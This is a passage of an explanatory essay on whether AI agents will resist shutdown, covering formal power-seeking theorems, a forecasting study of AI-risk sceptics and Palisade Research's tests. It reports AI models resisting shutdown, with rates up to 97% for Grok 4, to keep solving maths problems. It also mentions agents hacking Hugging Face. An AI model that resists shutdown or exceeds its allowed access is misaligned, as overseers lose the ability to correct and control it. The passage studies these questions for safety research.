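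Turner and colleagues cautioned that real tasks are often only partly observable, that trained systems rarely behave optimally, and that their results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. They also noted that designers usually try to specify a good reward, so nobody should treat an AI system's goal as arbitrary. They conjectured, but did not prove, that patient optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

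### Whether the count predicts behaviour

Suppose an agent values shutdown above every other outcome. Most ways of shuffling its values among the possible outcomes would make it avoid shutdown, but the agent acts on the values it has. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, compares this to his own choice between helping an old lady cross the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to his options greatly increases the number of shuffles that favour crime, but it hardly makes him more dangerous.

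A defender can reply that the count is only a starting point for someone who knows nothing about a system's goal. The disagreement is then about how much training narrows down the possible goals. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried to answer this with a 2023 theorem, which Thorstad sets out in his paper on the shutdown problem. They assumed that a trained agent performs perfectly in the situations it met in training, and that every goal consistent with this performance is equally likely. They then placed the agent in a new situation where it could either shut down or continue to states it could keep revisiting. If the agent is patient enough, adding more of these states can bring the probability that it chooses shutdown arbitrarily close to zero.

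Thorstad objects that training also affects how a model behaves in situations it did not contain. A model that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino snake just because it has never seen one. He seems right that treating all the remaining goals as equally likely is implausible for current models, which carry lessons from one situation to another, though he grants that they do so imperfectly. Training may also include few shutdown requests, so experiments are needed to find out how well a model's good behaviour carries over to them.

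Thorstad's other objection to counting involves a place he calls Dreamland. An agent that enters Dreamland can never leave, but it can move freely among many harmless internal states, such as counting sheep. Suppose there are ten of these states and three outcomes in the outside world. By the earlier calculation, entering Dreamland would be best in 10 cases out of 13. On this reasoning, engineers could neutralise most dangerous agents by giving them access to enough of these states.

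Nobody expects this to work, because a sensible agent would see that counting one sheep is much like counting another. That reply is reasonable, but it gives up the assumption that the outcomes have independent values. The defender has to explain why the outcomes of staying on differ in ways that matter to the agent while the states in Dreamland do not. This may well be true, since most goals people give machines concern the outside world. But it is a claim about which goals agents are likely to have, and the counting argument was meant to work without such a claim.

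Gallow accepts for the sake of argument that an agent's desires are random and still finds much less convergence than Bostrom did. He proves that in a single choice between two actions, random desires are equally likely to favour either. This is compatible with Turner's three cases out of four, because Turner's agent makes another choice after staying on, picking the best of three outcomes. If chance picked the outcome instead, the agent would be comparing one random value with the average of three, and each would be equally likely to be higher. The advantage of staying on therefore comes entirely from being able to choose later.

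Gallow finds that random desires favour actions that leave more choices open later. He says this is different from a bias towards survival, though the two can overlap in particular decisions. Shutdown looks like such a case, since an agent that is off can't choose anything. But the bias he found towards leaving less to chance may favour shutdown, since he suggests that keeping a highly disruptive agent alive may leave more to chance than ending it. Suppose shutdown has one certain outcome and there are two ways of staying on, each equally likely to lead to any of four outcomes of its own. If the outcomes' values are normally distributed and the agent makes no later choices, shutdown is best about 40% of the time and each way of staying on about 30%.

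The two results are therefore closer than they appear, and much of the remaining disagreement is about the size of the bias. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) separates three strengths of convergence: a random agent may be at least as likely to choose the favoured option as the alternative, more likely to choose it, or almost certain to choose it. Three cases out of four would be the middle strength. *The Veto Variable* (2026) replies that Gallow's own analysis still finds biases of the relevant kind, but concedes that their size is an open question. Biases of 51% and 99% would both confirm some version of the thesis but justify very different levels of worry.

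### Agents that prefer one future to another

Elliott Thornley's theorem of 2024 needs no count of possible goals. It concerns any agent that can influence whether someone presses its shutdown button. The agent may leave the button alone, make a press less likely, or make one more likely. As Thorstad presents it, the theorem rests on six assumptions:

1. The agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available.
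2. If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
3. It likes a higher chance of a result that it prefers.
4. It doesn't care how probability is divided among results between which it is indifferent.
5. It plans by predicting what it would choose at the next step and working backwards.
6. It doesn't care whether it has interfered with the button, only about what follows.

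Thornley proved that an agent of this kind will reliably try to prevent the button press if it prefers the future without one, and to cause the press if it prefers the future with one.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that someone will press an agent's off button, and the agent can lower that chance to 10% or raise it to 90%. It values the future without a press at 10 and the future with one at 4. Leaving the button alone is worth 7, encouraging a press is worth 4.6 and preventing one is worth 9.4, so the agent tries to prevent it. An engineer might respond by rewarding shutdown until the future with a press is worth 12. Leaving the button alone is now worth 11 and preventing a press 10.2, but encouraging one is worth 11.8, so the agent tries to get itself switched off. The agent lacks a reason to interfere only if the two futures have exactly the same value, and a small change in the value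 of either one would give it a reason again.

Thornley's assumptions don't require an agent to have a preference between every pair of futures, so he proposes avoiding the problem with agents that have preferences only between futures of the same length. Lacking a preference in this sense differs from indifference. Someone who is indifferent between two jobs will take whichever one adds a dollar to the salary, but someone who can't rank a career in music against one in law may still be unable to rank them when one pays a dollar more. An agent that can't rank a long life against a short one could therefore stay neutral even when the long life becomes slightly better. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) connects this approach with the off-switch game by treating the shutdown problem as a special case of an assistance game, in which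 a machine tries to help a person without fully knowing what that person wants.

Carissa Cullen and colleagues tested Thornley's proposal on small agents that collect coins in grid-shaped games. Some squares hold a button that makes the game longer. The agents learned to choose between game lengths almost at random and to collect nearly as many coins as possible in whatever length resulted.

Thorstad points out that this neutrality can make an agent earn less. If the short game offers 1 coin and the long game 100, an agent that chooses evenly between them averages about 50, while an ordinary agent always plays the long game and gets 100. There is no limit to how large this loss can be. Cullen and colleagues knew that their measure of usefulness does not capture it, because the measure compares an agent only with others that had the same amount of time. Thorstad argues that people should work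 out how serious shutdown resistance is before deciding whether to accept the loss.

### What is missing between resistance and catastrophe

Even a perfect proof that agents avoid shutdown would not establish the catastrophe claim. Thorstad argues that Turner's results are a reply to the objection that people could switch off an agent bent on disempowering humanity, but don't show that an agent would want to disempower humanity. An agent that wants to save the whales seeks power, in Turner's sense, when it puts itself in a better position to save them. Drawing on Gallow, Thorstad adds that disempowering people might even reduce an agent's options by leaving it fewer others to interact with.

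The informal arguments have a similar gap, because an agent with several goals won't necessarily give up the others to pursue one. Gallow says being a billionaire would help him achieve his goals, but he won't try to become one because of the time it would take. Thorstad would find money useful too, but wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it. An AI system with slightly wrong goals, such as an excessive fondness for people drinking green tea, is misaligned but not dangerous.

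Thorstad used GPT-4o, which was already far from the best model, to show that modern systems may not pursue a single goal regardless of the harm. He told it to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is decent evidence that a language model can understand what people mean by an instruction, but much weaker evidence about what a model would do during a long task, since a system can describe the right behaviour and still behave otherwise.

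Thorstad's main reply to Thornley is that an agent's preferences can depend on whether someone has asked it to stop. When his dog picks up something disgusting on a walk, the dog would rather eat it, but once he tells the dog to drop it, the dog prefers to drop it. Thornley's theorem describes what an agent prefers before anyone has made a request. In a catastrophe, people would presumably have already urgently asked the agent to shut down.

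A request can change an agent's choice by changing its beliefs. Suppose an agent values continuing its work at 10, shutting down at 0 and a catastrophe at −1,000, and thinks continuing has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe. Continuing is worth about 9, so the agent would rather stay on. If an urgent request raises its estimate to 5%, continuing is worth about −40, and it would rather shut down. This is compatible with all six of Thornley's assumptions. An agent might also dislike disobeying people for its own sake. That would violate the sixth assumption, because the agent would care about interfering with the button after someone had asked it to stop.

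The first of these responses works only if the agent gives a catastrophe a large negative value and trusts the person's warning. The off-switch game shows how that trust can fail. If the agent thinks that people usually panic over nothing, the request might raise its estimate of the risk only to 0.5%. Continuing would then be worth about 5, so the agent would stay on. Thorstad has therefore shown that Thornley's theorem doesn't by itself support the catastrophe claim, but he hasn't shown that future agents will respect a request. That depends mainly on whether training will reliably produce agents that care about what people want and take their warnings seriously, even when the agents are more capable than the people.

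### Whom the proofs have persuaded

According to Thorstad, theorists turned to proofs because their informal arguments had failed to persuade opponents. The podcast AXRP (2021) introduced an interview with Turner by saying that his research could help people judge how likely the stories about power-seeking machines are. But clear cases of a theorem changing someone's mind are hard to find. In an online discussion among safety researchers, one person reported being convinced by one of Turner's posts, but that person was already working on ways to measure an agent's power and was hardly a sceptic.

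The philosophers who examined the proofs most closely reached a narrower conclusion than Bostrom's. Gallow concluded that the convergence thesis contains "some grains of truth" but at best weakly supports the claim that superintelligence will probably lead to catastrophe. He called for less speculation and more careful empirical work. Thorstad remained unpersuaded of the catastrophe claim. These two are not a fair sample, because philosophers who find a theorem convincing have less reason to write a paper about it.

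There is also a more general reason to expect these proofs to change few minds. A valid proof shows that a conclusion follows from certain premises, so it should mainly affect people who accept the premises but doubt that the conclusion follows. Few of the sceptics in the 2019 thread or in Gates's interviews seem to have been in that position. Their usual objections concern better design and human oversight, which a theorem does not address if it assumes a fixed objective and no effective supervision. People who already accept the informal argument also have little to learn from the proof, except where it fails. Gallow's and Thornley's results are probably most useful for that, since they identify which assumption an engineer would have to break.

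Turner later became worried about how people were arguing for AI risk. In his essay *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, he wrote that some of the proposals lobbyists, activists and researchers were making in Washington seemed to rest on unsound arguments. He mainly criticized counting arguments, which infer that deceptive AI is likely from how many deceptive systems are possible. He has also rejected an idea behind many of his early posts on power-seeking, that a reward function specifies an agent's goal. He now thinks of reward as a signal that shapes a system during training. This weakens the link between his theorem and real systems, because a policy that would be optimal for a given reward may be a poor guide to what a system trained on that reward will do.

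He still fears that people will turn models into agents and give them large projects, and that governments will misuse them. The theorem remains valid, but he changed his mind about its relevance, which is hard to judge for someone who can't follow the proof. Anyone willing to do some arithmetic can check the example with four outcomes, but the general result requires a lot of notation, so most people will learn about it from someone else's summary. The summary "mathematicians have proved that AI will resist shutdown" leaves out the optimal policy, the patience and the arbitrary goal, which are the assumptions critics dispute.

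## What sceptical forecasters said would change their minds

Mathematical proofs don't seem to have persuaded many sceptics, so it makes sense to ask them what would. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people predict events, brought together 22 people who disagreed sharply about the danger from AI. It asked them to find questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best they found was whether AI systems would be able to avoid being switched off.

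The institute had already tried plain argument in a 2022 tournament in which 169 people forecast risks to humanity. Some were specialists, and others were "superforecasters", people with a proven record of accurate predictions. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion did not materially change either group's forecasts, although participants had incentives to share their best arguments. Critics replied that many participants had barely encountered the arguments before and needed more time to absorb them.

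The follow-up was an adversarial collaboration, a study in which opponents learn to describe each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds.

### Eight weeks of discussion

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the study in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. They chose eleven sceptics, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, who had forecast less than a 1% chance of extinction in the tournament and had explained their reasoning well. For the other side, they wanted eleven people likely to put the chance above 10%. They began with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, then looked more widely for AI safety researchers and for generalists who knew AI well.

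Everyone forecast the chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. The term covered human extinction, or a collapse that keeps the world economy below $1 trillion a year or the population below one million for at least a million years. This definition is strict. Ryan Greenblatt, commenting under the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* (2024), wrote that he thought extinction was perhaps five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes in general, though his views were otherwise close to the concerned group's. The forecast also has a deadline, unlike the catastrophe claim. Someone could believe that a future system would resist shutdown and cause a catastrophe, yet doubt that anyone will build such a system this century.

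The sceptics started by reading a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky on why this century may be the most important in history. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, where they summarised each other's views and looked for questions they might disagree on. Moderators ran about 35 of these hour-long calls. Participants also argued on a private forum, and most of the sceptics attended three sessions with experts on AI risk, including one from DeepMind. The institute paid for up to ten hours a week. The median sceptic worked 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31.

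The sceptics' median forecast of the chance of catastrophe rose from 0.10% at the start to 0.12% at the end, while the concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%. The sceptics' mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46%, so the rise in their median is weak evidence that they had become more worried. Five sceptics raised their forecasts, four lowered them, and one other raised a forecast only because the original contained a typing error.

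Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. But three of the six attributed this to how policymakers and the public had responded to AI after the release of GPT-4. Only one gave a reason that might have come from the discussions, a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans appeared. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show what these people would have thought in June 2023 if they hadn't taken part.

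The two groups disagreed even when the question included catastrophes with many survivors. The concerned group's median probability that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within five years was 32%, and the sceptics' was 1%. Both groups expected AI to become highly capable. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that by 2100 it would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work, and the concerned group gave 88%. But they disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median concerned participant expected this by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450.

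The two groups' forecasts were much closer over the next thousand years. The concerned group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, to at least one of several severe outcomes, such as extinction or the loss of half the population. The sceptics expected most of this danger to come long after 2030, spread over many centuries, which makes it harder for any finding before then to change their minds.

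### What each side understood

At the end, the team asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side. The concerned participants described the sceptics' position much as the sceptics did: extinction would require many things to go wrong, killing everybody is hard, the case for danger is mostly theoretical, and people have controlled dangerous technologies before. For the concerned side, the sceptics listed the difficulty of alignment, the speed of progress, the pressure on companies to be careless, and instrumental convergence.

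One sceptic, whom the report calls Eve, listed among the concerned group's best arguments that instrumental convergence was "possible, perhaps likely, under certain preconditions". This summary of the thesis is better than many supporters give, because it mentions the conditions. Another sceptic, Blake, wrote, as an opponent might, that the sceptics had given no convincing reason to dismiss the thesis. Both could state the other side's argument, and both still gave catastrophe a very low probability.

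The sceptics' summaries left out the concerned group's argument that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive, so disaster is the default. The argument had come up on at least one call. Teshi, a concerned participant, noticed that sceptics multiplied the probabilities of everything that had to go wrong, while the concerned multiplied the probabilities of everything that had to go right. If four steps each have a 50% chance, the probability of catastrophe is about 6% when catastrophe needs all four, and about 94% when survival does. People can therefore agree about every step and still disagree this much about the risk, depending on which outcome they treat as the default.

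Listing an opponent's arguments is also a modest test of understanding. The researchers grouped the answers themselves and don't report asking anyone to judge them without knowing who wrote them. Some participants complained that the other side had misunderstood them. Seven of the eleven sceptics were satisfied with the other group and one was dissatisfied. Among the concerned, six were satisfied and three were not.

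The sceptics' main objection to instrumental convergence was that showing it is possible does not show it is likely. Dean argued that deception takes effort and complicates a system's behaviour, so deceptive systems would tend to perform worse than honest ones. He thought that what people call power-seeking usually looks more like a Mario bot that learns to stand still because its badly written goal makes that the easiest option. Ash pointed out that violence is risky for whoever starts it, which is why predators choose their prey carefully. Stella, from the concerned group, answered a different objection, that a limited goal would remove the danger. She said that a system with a limited goal can still have reasons to pursue the usual instrumental goals, and that somebody will eventually build one with an unlimited goal.

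No participant could prove their case to the other side. Blake said that in most fields people can check a theory against observation or a trusted mathematical model, and that the case for AI risk had neither. Gus had followed the convergence arguments but had learned at college to distrust thought experiments in general. A better argument was unlikely to change the minds of people like Blake and Gus, but an observation might.

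### How much an answer is worth

The participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas for such observations. The team turned the 33 most promising into questions and asked for forecasts, recommending about ten minutes on each. Four questions got about an hour.

The team ranked them by value of information, which measures how much a person expects an answer to change their belief. An answer that would change the person's belief a lot adds little to this value if they are almost sure it won't come, and even a likely answer adds nothing if it wouldn't change their belief.

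Rosenberg and colleagues explain this with an invented forecaster called Alice, who gives AI catastrophe a 20% chance. She thinks there is a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown. If it does, her forecast will rise to 28%. Her forecast if it doesn't follows from these numbers. Write $p$ for her present forecast, $c$ for the chance of a "yes", and $q_1$ and $q_0$ for her forecasts after a "yes" and a "no". Conditional forecasts have to average out to the present one, so

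$$q_0=\frac{p-c\,q_1}{1-c}=\frac{0.20-0.35\times0.28}{0.65}\approx0.157.$$

The team worked out participants' forecasts after a "no" in this way and never asked for them directly.

The published figures match a standard formula from information theory. A person's uncertainty about an event of probability $x$ is

$$H(x)=-x\log_{10}x-(1-x)\log_{10}(1-x).$$

This is zero when the person is certain and highest at 50%. The value of a question is the drop in uncertainty that the person expects from learning the answer:

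$$\text{VOI}=H(p)-\big[c\,H(q_1)+(1-c)\,H(q_0)\big].$$

Alice's uncertainty is 0.2173. A "yes" would raise it to 0.2575, because her forecast would move to 28%, which is closer to an even chance. A "no" would lower it to 0.1888. The weighted average of the two is 0.2128, so she expects the answer to reduce her uncertainty by about 0.0045. Learning for certain whether AI would cause a catastrophe would remove all 0.2173. The question is therefore about 2% as informative to her, which would place it among the better questions for the concerned group.

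Someone at 0.1% has very little uncertainty, so an oracle would be worth only 0.0034 to them, compared with 0.24 to someone at 25%. To compare the groups fairly, the team also expressed each value as a percentage of the oracle's value to that person.

The averaging rule also limits what a sceptic can consistently say. Someone at 0.1% can give at most a 10% chance to ever reaching 1%, since a 10% chance of 1% already accounts for the whole 0.1%. A sceptic with such a low forecast therefore has to doubt, more or less, that anything will change their mind by 2030, though saying so may sound stubborn. Even so, the median sceptic's own best question was worth about 10% of a perfect answer, compared with about 5% for the median concerned participant's.

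### Ability to avoid shutdown

Several questions dealt with self-preservation. The most important was about ARC Evals, an organisation now called METR that tests whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. The answer would be "yes" if ARC Evals or a similar project concluded by the end of 2030 that leading models could "devise effective strategies for autonomous replication", "effectively acquire resources" and "successfully evade being deactivated when operating 'in the wild'".

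The "IC demonstration" (instrumental convergence) question required four or more "peer-reviewed examples of AI models in different domains independently demonstrating convergent instrumental subgoals". "Power-seeking shutdown" asked whether developers would try to disable or destroy one of their own systems, which had cost at least $10 million, after it had shown power-seeking behaviour. Qualifying behaviour included opening a bank account without being told to, hacking, resisting its developers' efforts to restrain it, and seizing weapons. The table gives each group's median answers.

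| Question (answer due by 2030) | Sceptics: chance of "yes" | Sceptics: catastrophe if "yes" / "no" | Concerned: chance of "yes" | Concerned: catastrophe if "yes" / "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find models able to replicate, gain resources and evade deactivation (one hour) | 1% | 1.00% / 0.10% | 25% | 25% / 22.78% |
| Almost the same question (ten minutes) | 1% | 0.25% / 0.15% | 40% | 20% / 12% |
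| Developers try to disable a power-seeking system | 5% | 0.20% / 0.12% | 30% | 30% / 17.78% |
| Four published demonstrations of convergent subgoals | 14% | 0.15% / 0.10% | 65% | 21% / 21% |

The evaluators' finding would raise the median sceptical forecast tenfold, and four published papers would raise it by 50%. The 50% figure overstates the papers' effect, because their value of information was zero for the median member of each group. At least half of the sceptics who answered expected no change.

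The participants' comments help explain this. Ume, who was concerned about AI, wouldn't update much because such behaviour is "not very difficult to demonstrate". Gus had already reviewed a paper that claimed to show it and expected more. Wesley wanted to know who would decide what counted. They thought papers like these would appear whether or not AI was going to cause a catastrophe, so the papers would be weak evidence that it would. Rosenberg and colleagues suspect that the wording was part of the reason, since both groups considered instrumental convergence important to the overall risk.

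Having a reason to avoid shutdown is also different from being able to avoid it. A model in a laboratory can have such a reason without posing a threat to anybody. The evaluators' question was about ability, and it bore directly on the sceptics' belief that people would stay in control. It combined escaping deactivation with copying and gaining resources, so a "yes" would mean that switching off one machine might not be enough. Field's respondents also disagreed more about whether people could turn AI off than about self-preservation drives.

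However, the evaluators' question is about ability, so we could learn little from it about whether a model would avoid shutdown of its own accord. A model that escaped only because its testers had told it to try might qualify. If so, the finding that moved the sceptics most wouldn't show that models tend to resist shutdown, and the papers that might show this hardly moved them. Experiments in which a model disables a shutdown script, such as those by Palisade Research, are more like those papers than like the evaluators' finding.

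The figures for "Power-seeking shutdown" are modest, probably because a "yes" would be partly reassuring. It would mean that an expensive system had misbehaved, but also that its developers had noticed and tried to stop it. Some of the qualifying behaviour was also mild. If an assistant opened a bank account without permission, its developers would be alarmed, but a sceptic would learn little about the risk of extinction.

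If evaluators found nothing by 2030, the sceptics would barely be reassured. A single person who held the group's median forecasts would see a 1% chance that evaluators make the finding and, if they do, a 1% chance that a catastrophe follows. That puts the chance of both at 0.01%, a tenth of the person's total forecast of 0.1%. The other 0.09% is the chance that evaluators find nothing by 2030 and AI causes a catastrophe anyway.

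The tenfold rise calls for some caution because participants spent an hour on the evaluators' question but only ten minutes on the published papers. When they spent ten minutes on almost the same evaluators' question, the medians were 0.25% after a "yes" and 0.15% after a "no", much closer to their answers about the papers. The sceptics still learned slightly more from the evaluators' question at ten minutes, so it may well be more informative than the papers, but how much more is very uncertain. Longer thought could have made them take the finding more seriously, and in a group of eleven, one or two changed answers could move the median a long way.

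The medians after a "yes" and a "no" can also belong to different people. Flint, who ranked in the middle of the sceptics by value of information on this question, would have gone only from 1.10% to 1.30% after a "yes", and Blake from 0.20% to 0.22%. Others must have expected proportionally larger changes, but a tenfold rise doesn't describe sceptics in general. James said a "yes" might not matter to him because the models might only just pass, might never operate outside a test, and might not have harmed anyone, and because people would probably respond with better safeguards.

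The concerned participants disagreed about what a "yes" would mean. Xander would have raised his forecast by ten percentage points, because dangerous systems would be closer than he had thought. Zoe would have been slightly less worried, because evaluators good enough to catch this behaviour by 2030 might catch other problems in time.

This question was still the best one for bringing the two sides together. In 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant, one of the question's two versions was expected to reduce disagreement the most. The expected reduction was typically small. Blake and Yael, the report's example pair, began 22.7 percentage points apart and could expect to end up about one point closer.

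Yael and Blake would get closer only if the answer was "no". Yael would fall from 22.9% to 19.4%, while Blake would stay at about 0.2%. If the answer was "yes", Yael would rise to 30.5% and Blake would hardly move, leaving them about 30 points apart. The two sides agreed that a "yes" would be bad news, but for a pair like this, a successful demonstration of AI avoiding shutdown would widen the gap.

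### Waiting for the right people to worry

For the sceptics, the most informative question due by 2030 was whether the median superforecaster from the 2022 tournament would by then give at least a 5% chance of extinction from AI. The median sceptic gave this a 5% chance. The sceptics' median forecast of catastrophe was 1.00% if the superforecasters' median reached that level and 0.02% if it didn't.

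The concerned group's matching question was about five well-known alignment researchers: Paul Christiano, Nate Soares, Neel Nanda, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah. The median concerned forecast would be 6% if at least three of them said by 2030 that they had halved their estimate of the risk, and about 32% if not. The same news would barely change the sceptics' forecasts, and seven of the nine who answered wouldn't change theirs at all. Gus said that these researchers seemed to think very differently from him, so if they couldn't convince him now, he wasn't sure why a change in their views should.

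Rosenberg and colleagues think people mostly treated their peers as a source of information, reasoning that if careful forecasters became worried, something must have happened to worry them. This is reasonable, since nobody has time to check every experiment. People may also simply want to agree with their own group, and the study can't separate the two explanations.

A peer's change of mind is unusual evidence because something else must have caused it. Nine of the eleven sceptics were superforecasters from the tournament, so the question was partly about themselves. If they all waited for the others to become worried, none of them would change their minds. The answer therefore shows whom the sceptics trust, but not what would persuade the first of them. It suggests that an experiment will have more effect on sceptics if people like them check it and find it convincing, and that endorsements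 from alignment researchers may do little to persuade them.

A question about scientists from other fields gives this some support. The team asked participants to imagine a panel of 100 evolutionary biologists, neuroscientists, anthropologists and complex-systems researchers, at least 40% of whom agreed that most sufficiently intelligent agents would pursue goals such as self-preservation. The median value of this information to both groups was zero. The sceptics didn't accept a theory they distrusted just because many experts in related subjects endorsed it.

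### Predicted and actual changes of mind

All these figures are people's predictions of how they would react. Little is known about how accurate such predictions are, and the study itself gives reasons to doubt them. The concerned participants generally expected particular policies to make little difference to their forecasts. The median participant in each group assigned no value of information to a requirement that developers test AI systems before deployment. But three concerned participants lowered their forecasts because governments and the public began to pay more attention to AI during the study. One went from 60% to 30%, partly for this reason.

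A wave of public attention is much broader than a single law, so this isn't strictly a contradiction. But it shows how easily a list of specific questions can leave out what will change people's minds.

More time to think could reverse an answer. One question asked about two separate events in which AI killed large and increasing numbers of people. After about ten minutes, the median concerned participant would have raised their forecast of catastrophe to 37%. With about an hour, the median was 17%, lower than where the group had started, and individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. The researchers dropped thirteen logically inconsistent answers, about 2% of the total.

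A sceptic and a worried person may also imagine different events when they read the same question. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of asking whether an AI will resist being shut down. A worried person might picture a system defying powerful governments, while a sceptic might expect a "yes" to be true only on a technicality. Suppose a sceptic thinks that nine out of ten ways of getting a "yes" would be trivial and leave their forecast at 0.1%, while the tenth would be frightening and raise it to 5%. Asked what they would forecast after a "yes", they should answer 0.59%, the weighted average. But once they saw what had happened, their forecast would be either 0.1% or 5%.

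The small changes that sceptics predicted are therefore equally compatible with a large reaction to a sufficiently serious event and with almost no reaction, if sceptics can always find a reason to call the event trivial. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, which shows how hard it may be to settle the matter. Hacking is on the list of power-seeking behaviour, but a "yes" also requires that the developer then tried to disable or destroy the system, and people could argue for a long time about whether limiting or pausing it would count.

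The institute expects most of the questions to resolve in 2030. It doesn't appear to have published a new survey of the 22 participants, so outsiders can't tell whether events since 2023 have changed their minds in the way they predicted. Surveying them again would be one of the more useful things a researcher could do on this subject, because the researcher could compare their new answers with the recorded ones rather than rely on their memories. The results still wouldn't show how sceptics in general respond, because there are only 22 participants and they were chosen for their strong disagreement and willingness to talk.

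Forecasting records don't yet show which group to trust either. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, superforecasters and experts from the 2022 tournament did about equally well overall on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the institute wrote that it hopes the 2030 questions will show whether people who predict well five to eight years ahead hold different views about the long-term danger. But even a clear winner in 2030 would have shown skill only over several years, while the forecast that divides the two groups runs to 2100.

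## The shutdown tests by Palisade Research

Most of the sceptical forecasters in the 2023 study expected published experiments on self-preservation to change their minds very little. Palisade Research, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies whether people can keep control of advanced AI, reported the first results of the best-known experiment of this kind in May 2025 and then extended the test over several months.

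### What the models did

Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish gave thirteen leading models a list of maths problems to solve on a computer. A model had to run a command to get each new problem. Partway through, it saw a notice that its next request would trigger a shutdown. A model that accepted the shutdown would request the next problem and be shut down with its task unfinished. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it prevented the shutdown and went on to answer later problems.

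They also varied what they told the models about shutdown. Thorstad gives these resistance rates from their paper for the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4. The first row shows the range across all three. For the two strongest wordings, he gives only Grok 4's rates.

| What the instructions said | o3 | GPT-5 | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about complying with shutdown | 88–95% | 88–95% | 88–95% |
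| Comply with shutdown | 2% | 0% | 72% |
| Comply even if it interrupts the task | – | – | 67% |
| Shutdown takes priority over every other instruction | – | – | 2% |

Thorstad finds the first row unsurprising because the models had little reason not to resist. The second row is stranger, because Grok 4 still resisted in most of its trials when given an instruction that almost eliminated resistance in two other models.

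Other accounts give different numbers. Chin writes that in the first round o3 resisted in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 after an explicit instruction to allow shutdown. He also says Grok 4 still resisted about 90% of the time under the strongest wording, while Thorstad reports 2%. The placement of the instruction may explain the difference. News Ghana's *Advanced AI Systems Display Self Preservation Tendencies* gives Grok 4's initial rate as 92.6%, falling to 72% after an instruction to comply but rising to 97% when that instruction was in the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions to a model. The last figure is odd, because developers usually intend the system prompt to carry more weight than a user's message. Someone quoting a single rate for Grok 4 could choose anything from 2% to 97%, depending on the instruction's wording and placement.

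### Were the instructions ambiguous?

Rajamanoharan and Nanda replied in July 2025 that the models were confused about which instruction took priority. They rebuilt the test from transcripts that Palisade had released and ran each version 1,000 times on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used a stricter measure than Palisade's, counting a model as compliant only if it requested the next problem immediately after the notice. A model that inspected its environment first and then shut down still failed.

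With no instruction about shutdown, Gemini complied 7% of the time. When the researchers told it in advance that a shutdown notice might appear and that it must comply, it complied 84% of the time. They read its written reasoning in the remaining cases and found that it always mentioned finishing the task, or at least not losing answers it had not yet submitted. In 89% of these cases, the reasoning also raised the possibility that the notice was part of the real challenge.

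Palisade then put shutdown above all other instructions and told the model to keep requesting problems, because it had sometimes done nothing, treating inaction as the way to accept a shutdown. Compliance reached 100%, and stayed there when Palisade also told the model that it would be wiped and replaced by a newer one. The same instructions also worked on o3 and o4-mini, which OpenAI had developed separately. With no failures in 1,000 runs, the true failure rate is probably below 0.3%, at least in this set-up.

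A commenter under *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity* doubted that the earlier instruction had been unclear. If a teacher sets a maths quiz and tells the class to give up their pens if anybody comes for them, the commenter argued, it would be strange for a student to hide the pen. One of the two authors agreed that this was what had made Palisade's result so surprising, but he changed his mind after reading the model's reasoning, because a very easy quiz and a sudden, dramatic notice look like a trick.

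Another commenter asked whether a general statement, such as "your real goal is to obey the intent of the user", would have worked too. An author answered that it wouldn't, because the user's intent is unclear to the model in such a weird situation. This makes the result less reassuring, since the fix depended on someone already knowing about the behaviour and writing an instruction against it, which nobody can do for a problem they haven't thought of. Rajamanoharan and Nanda don't claim that their wording would work elsewhere. They think the test shows a risk of accidents, in which an agent does harm because its instructions were unclear, more than a risk of models pursuing aims of their own.

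While Rajamanoharan and Nanda were writing, Palisade published its own tests of clearer instructions and found that some resistance remained. They tried Palisade's wording in their version of the test, and it worked less well than their own. That explains part of the difference between the teams' results, and it shows how much the results depend on a few sentences of instructions.

The teams disagree less than their exchange suggests. One of Palisade's researchers later wrote that both sides largely attributed the behaviour to something like a drive to complete the task, and that Palisade had never claimed the models had a general survival motive. The DeepMind results are good evidence against a strong wish to survive for its own sake, but much weaker evidence against instrumental self-preservation. A model that keeps itself running to finish its maths problems is a small example of instrumental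 self-preservation, even if it has misjudged what the user wanted.

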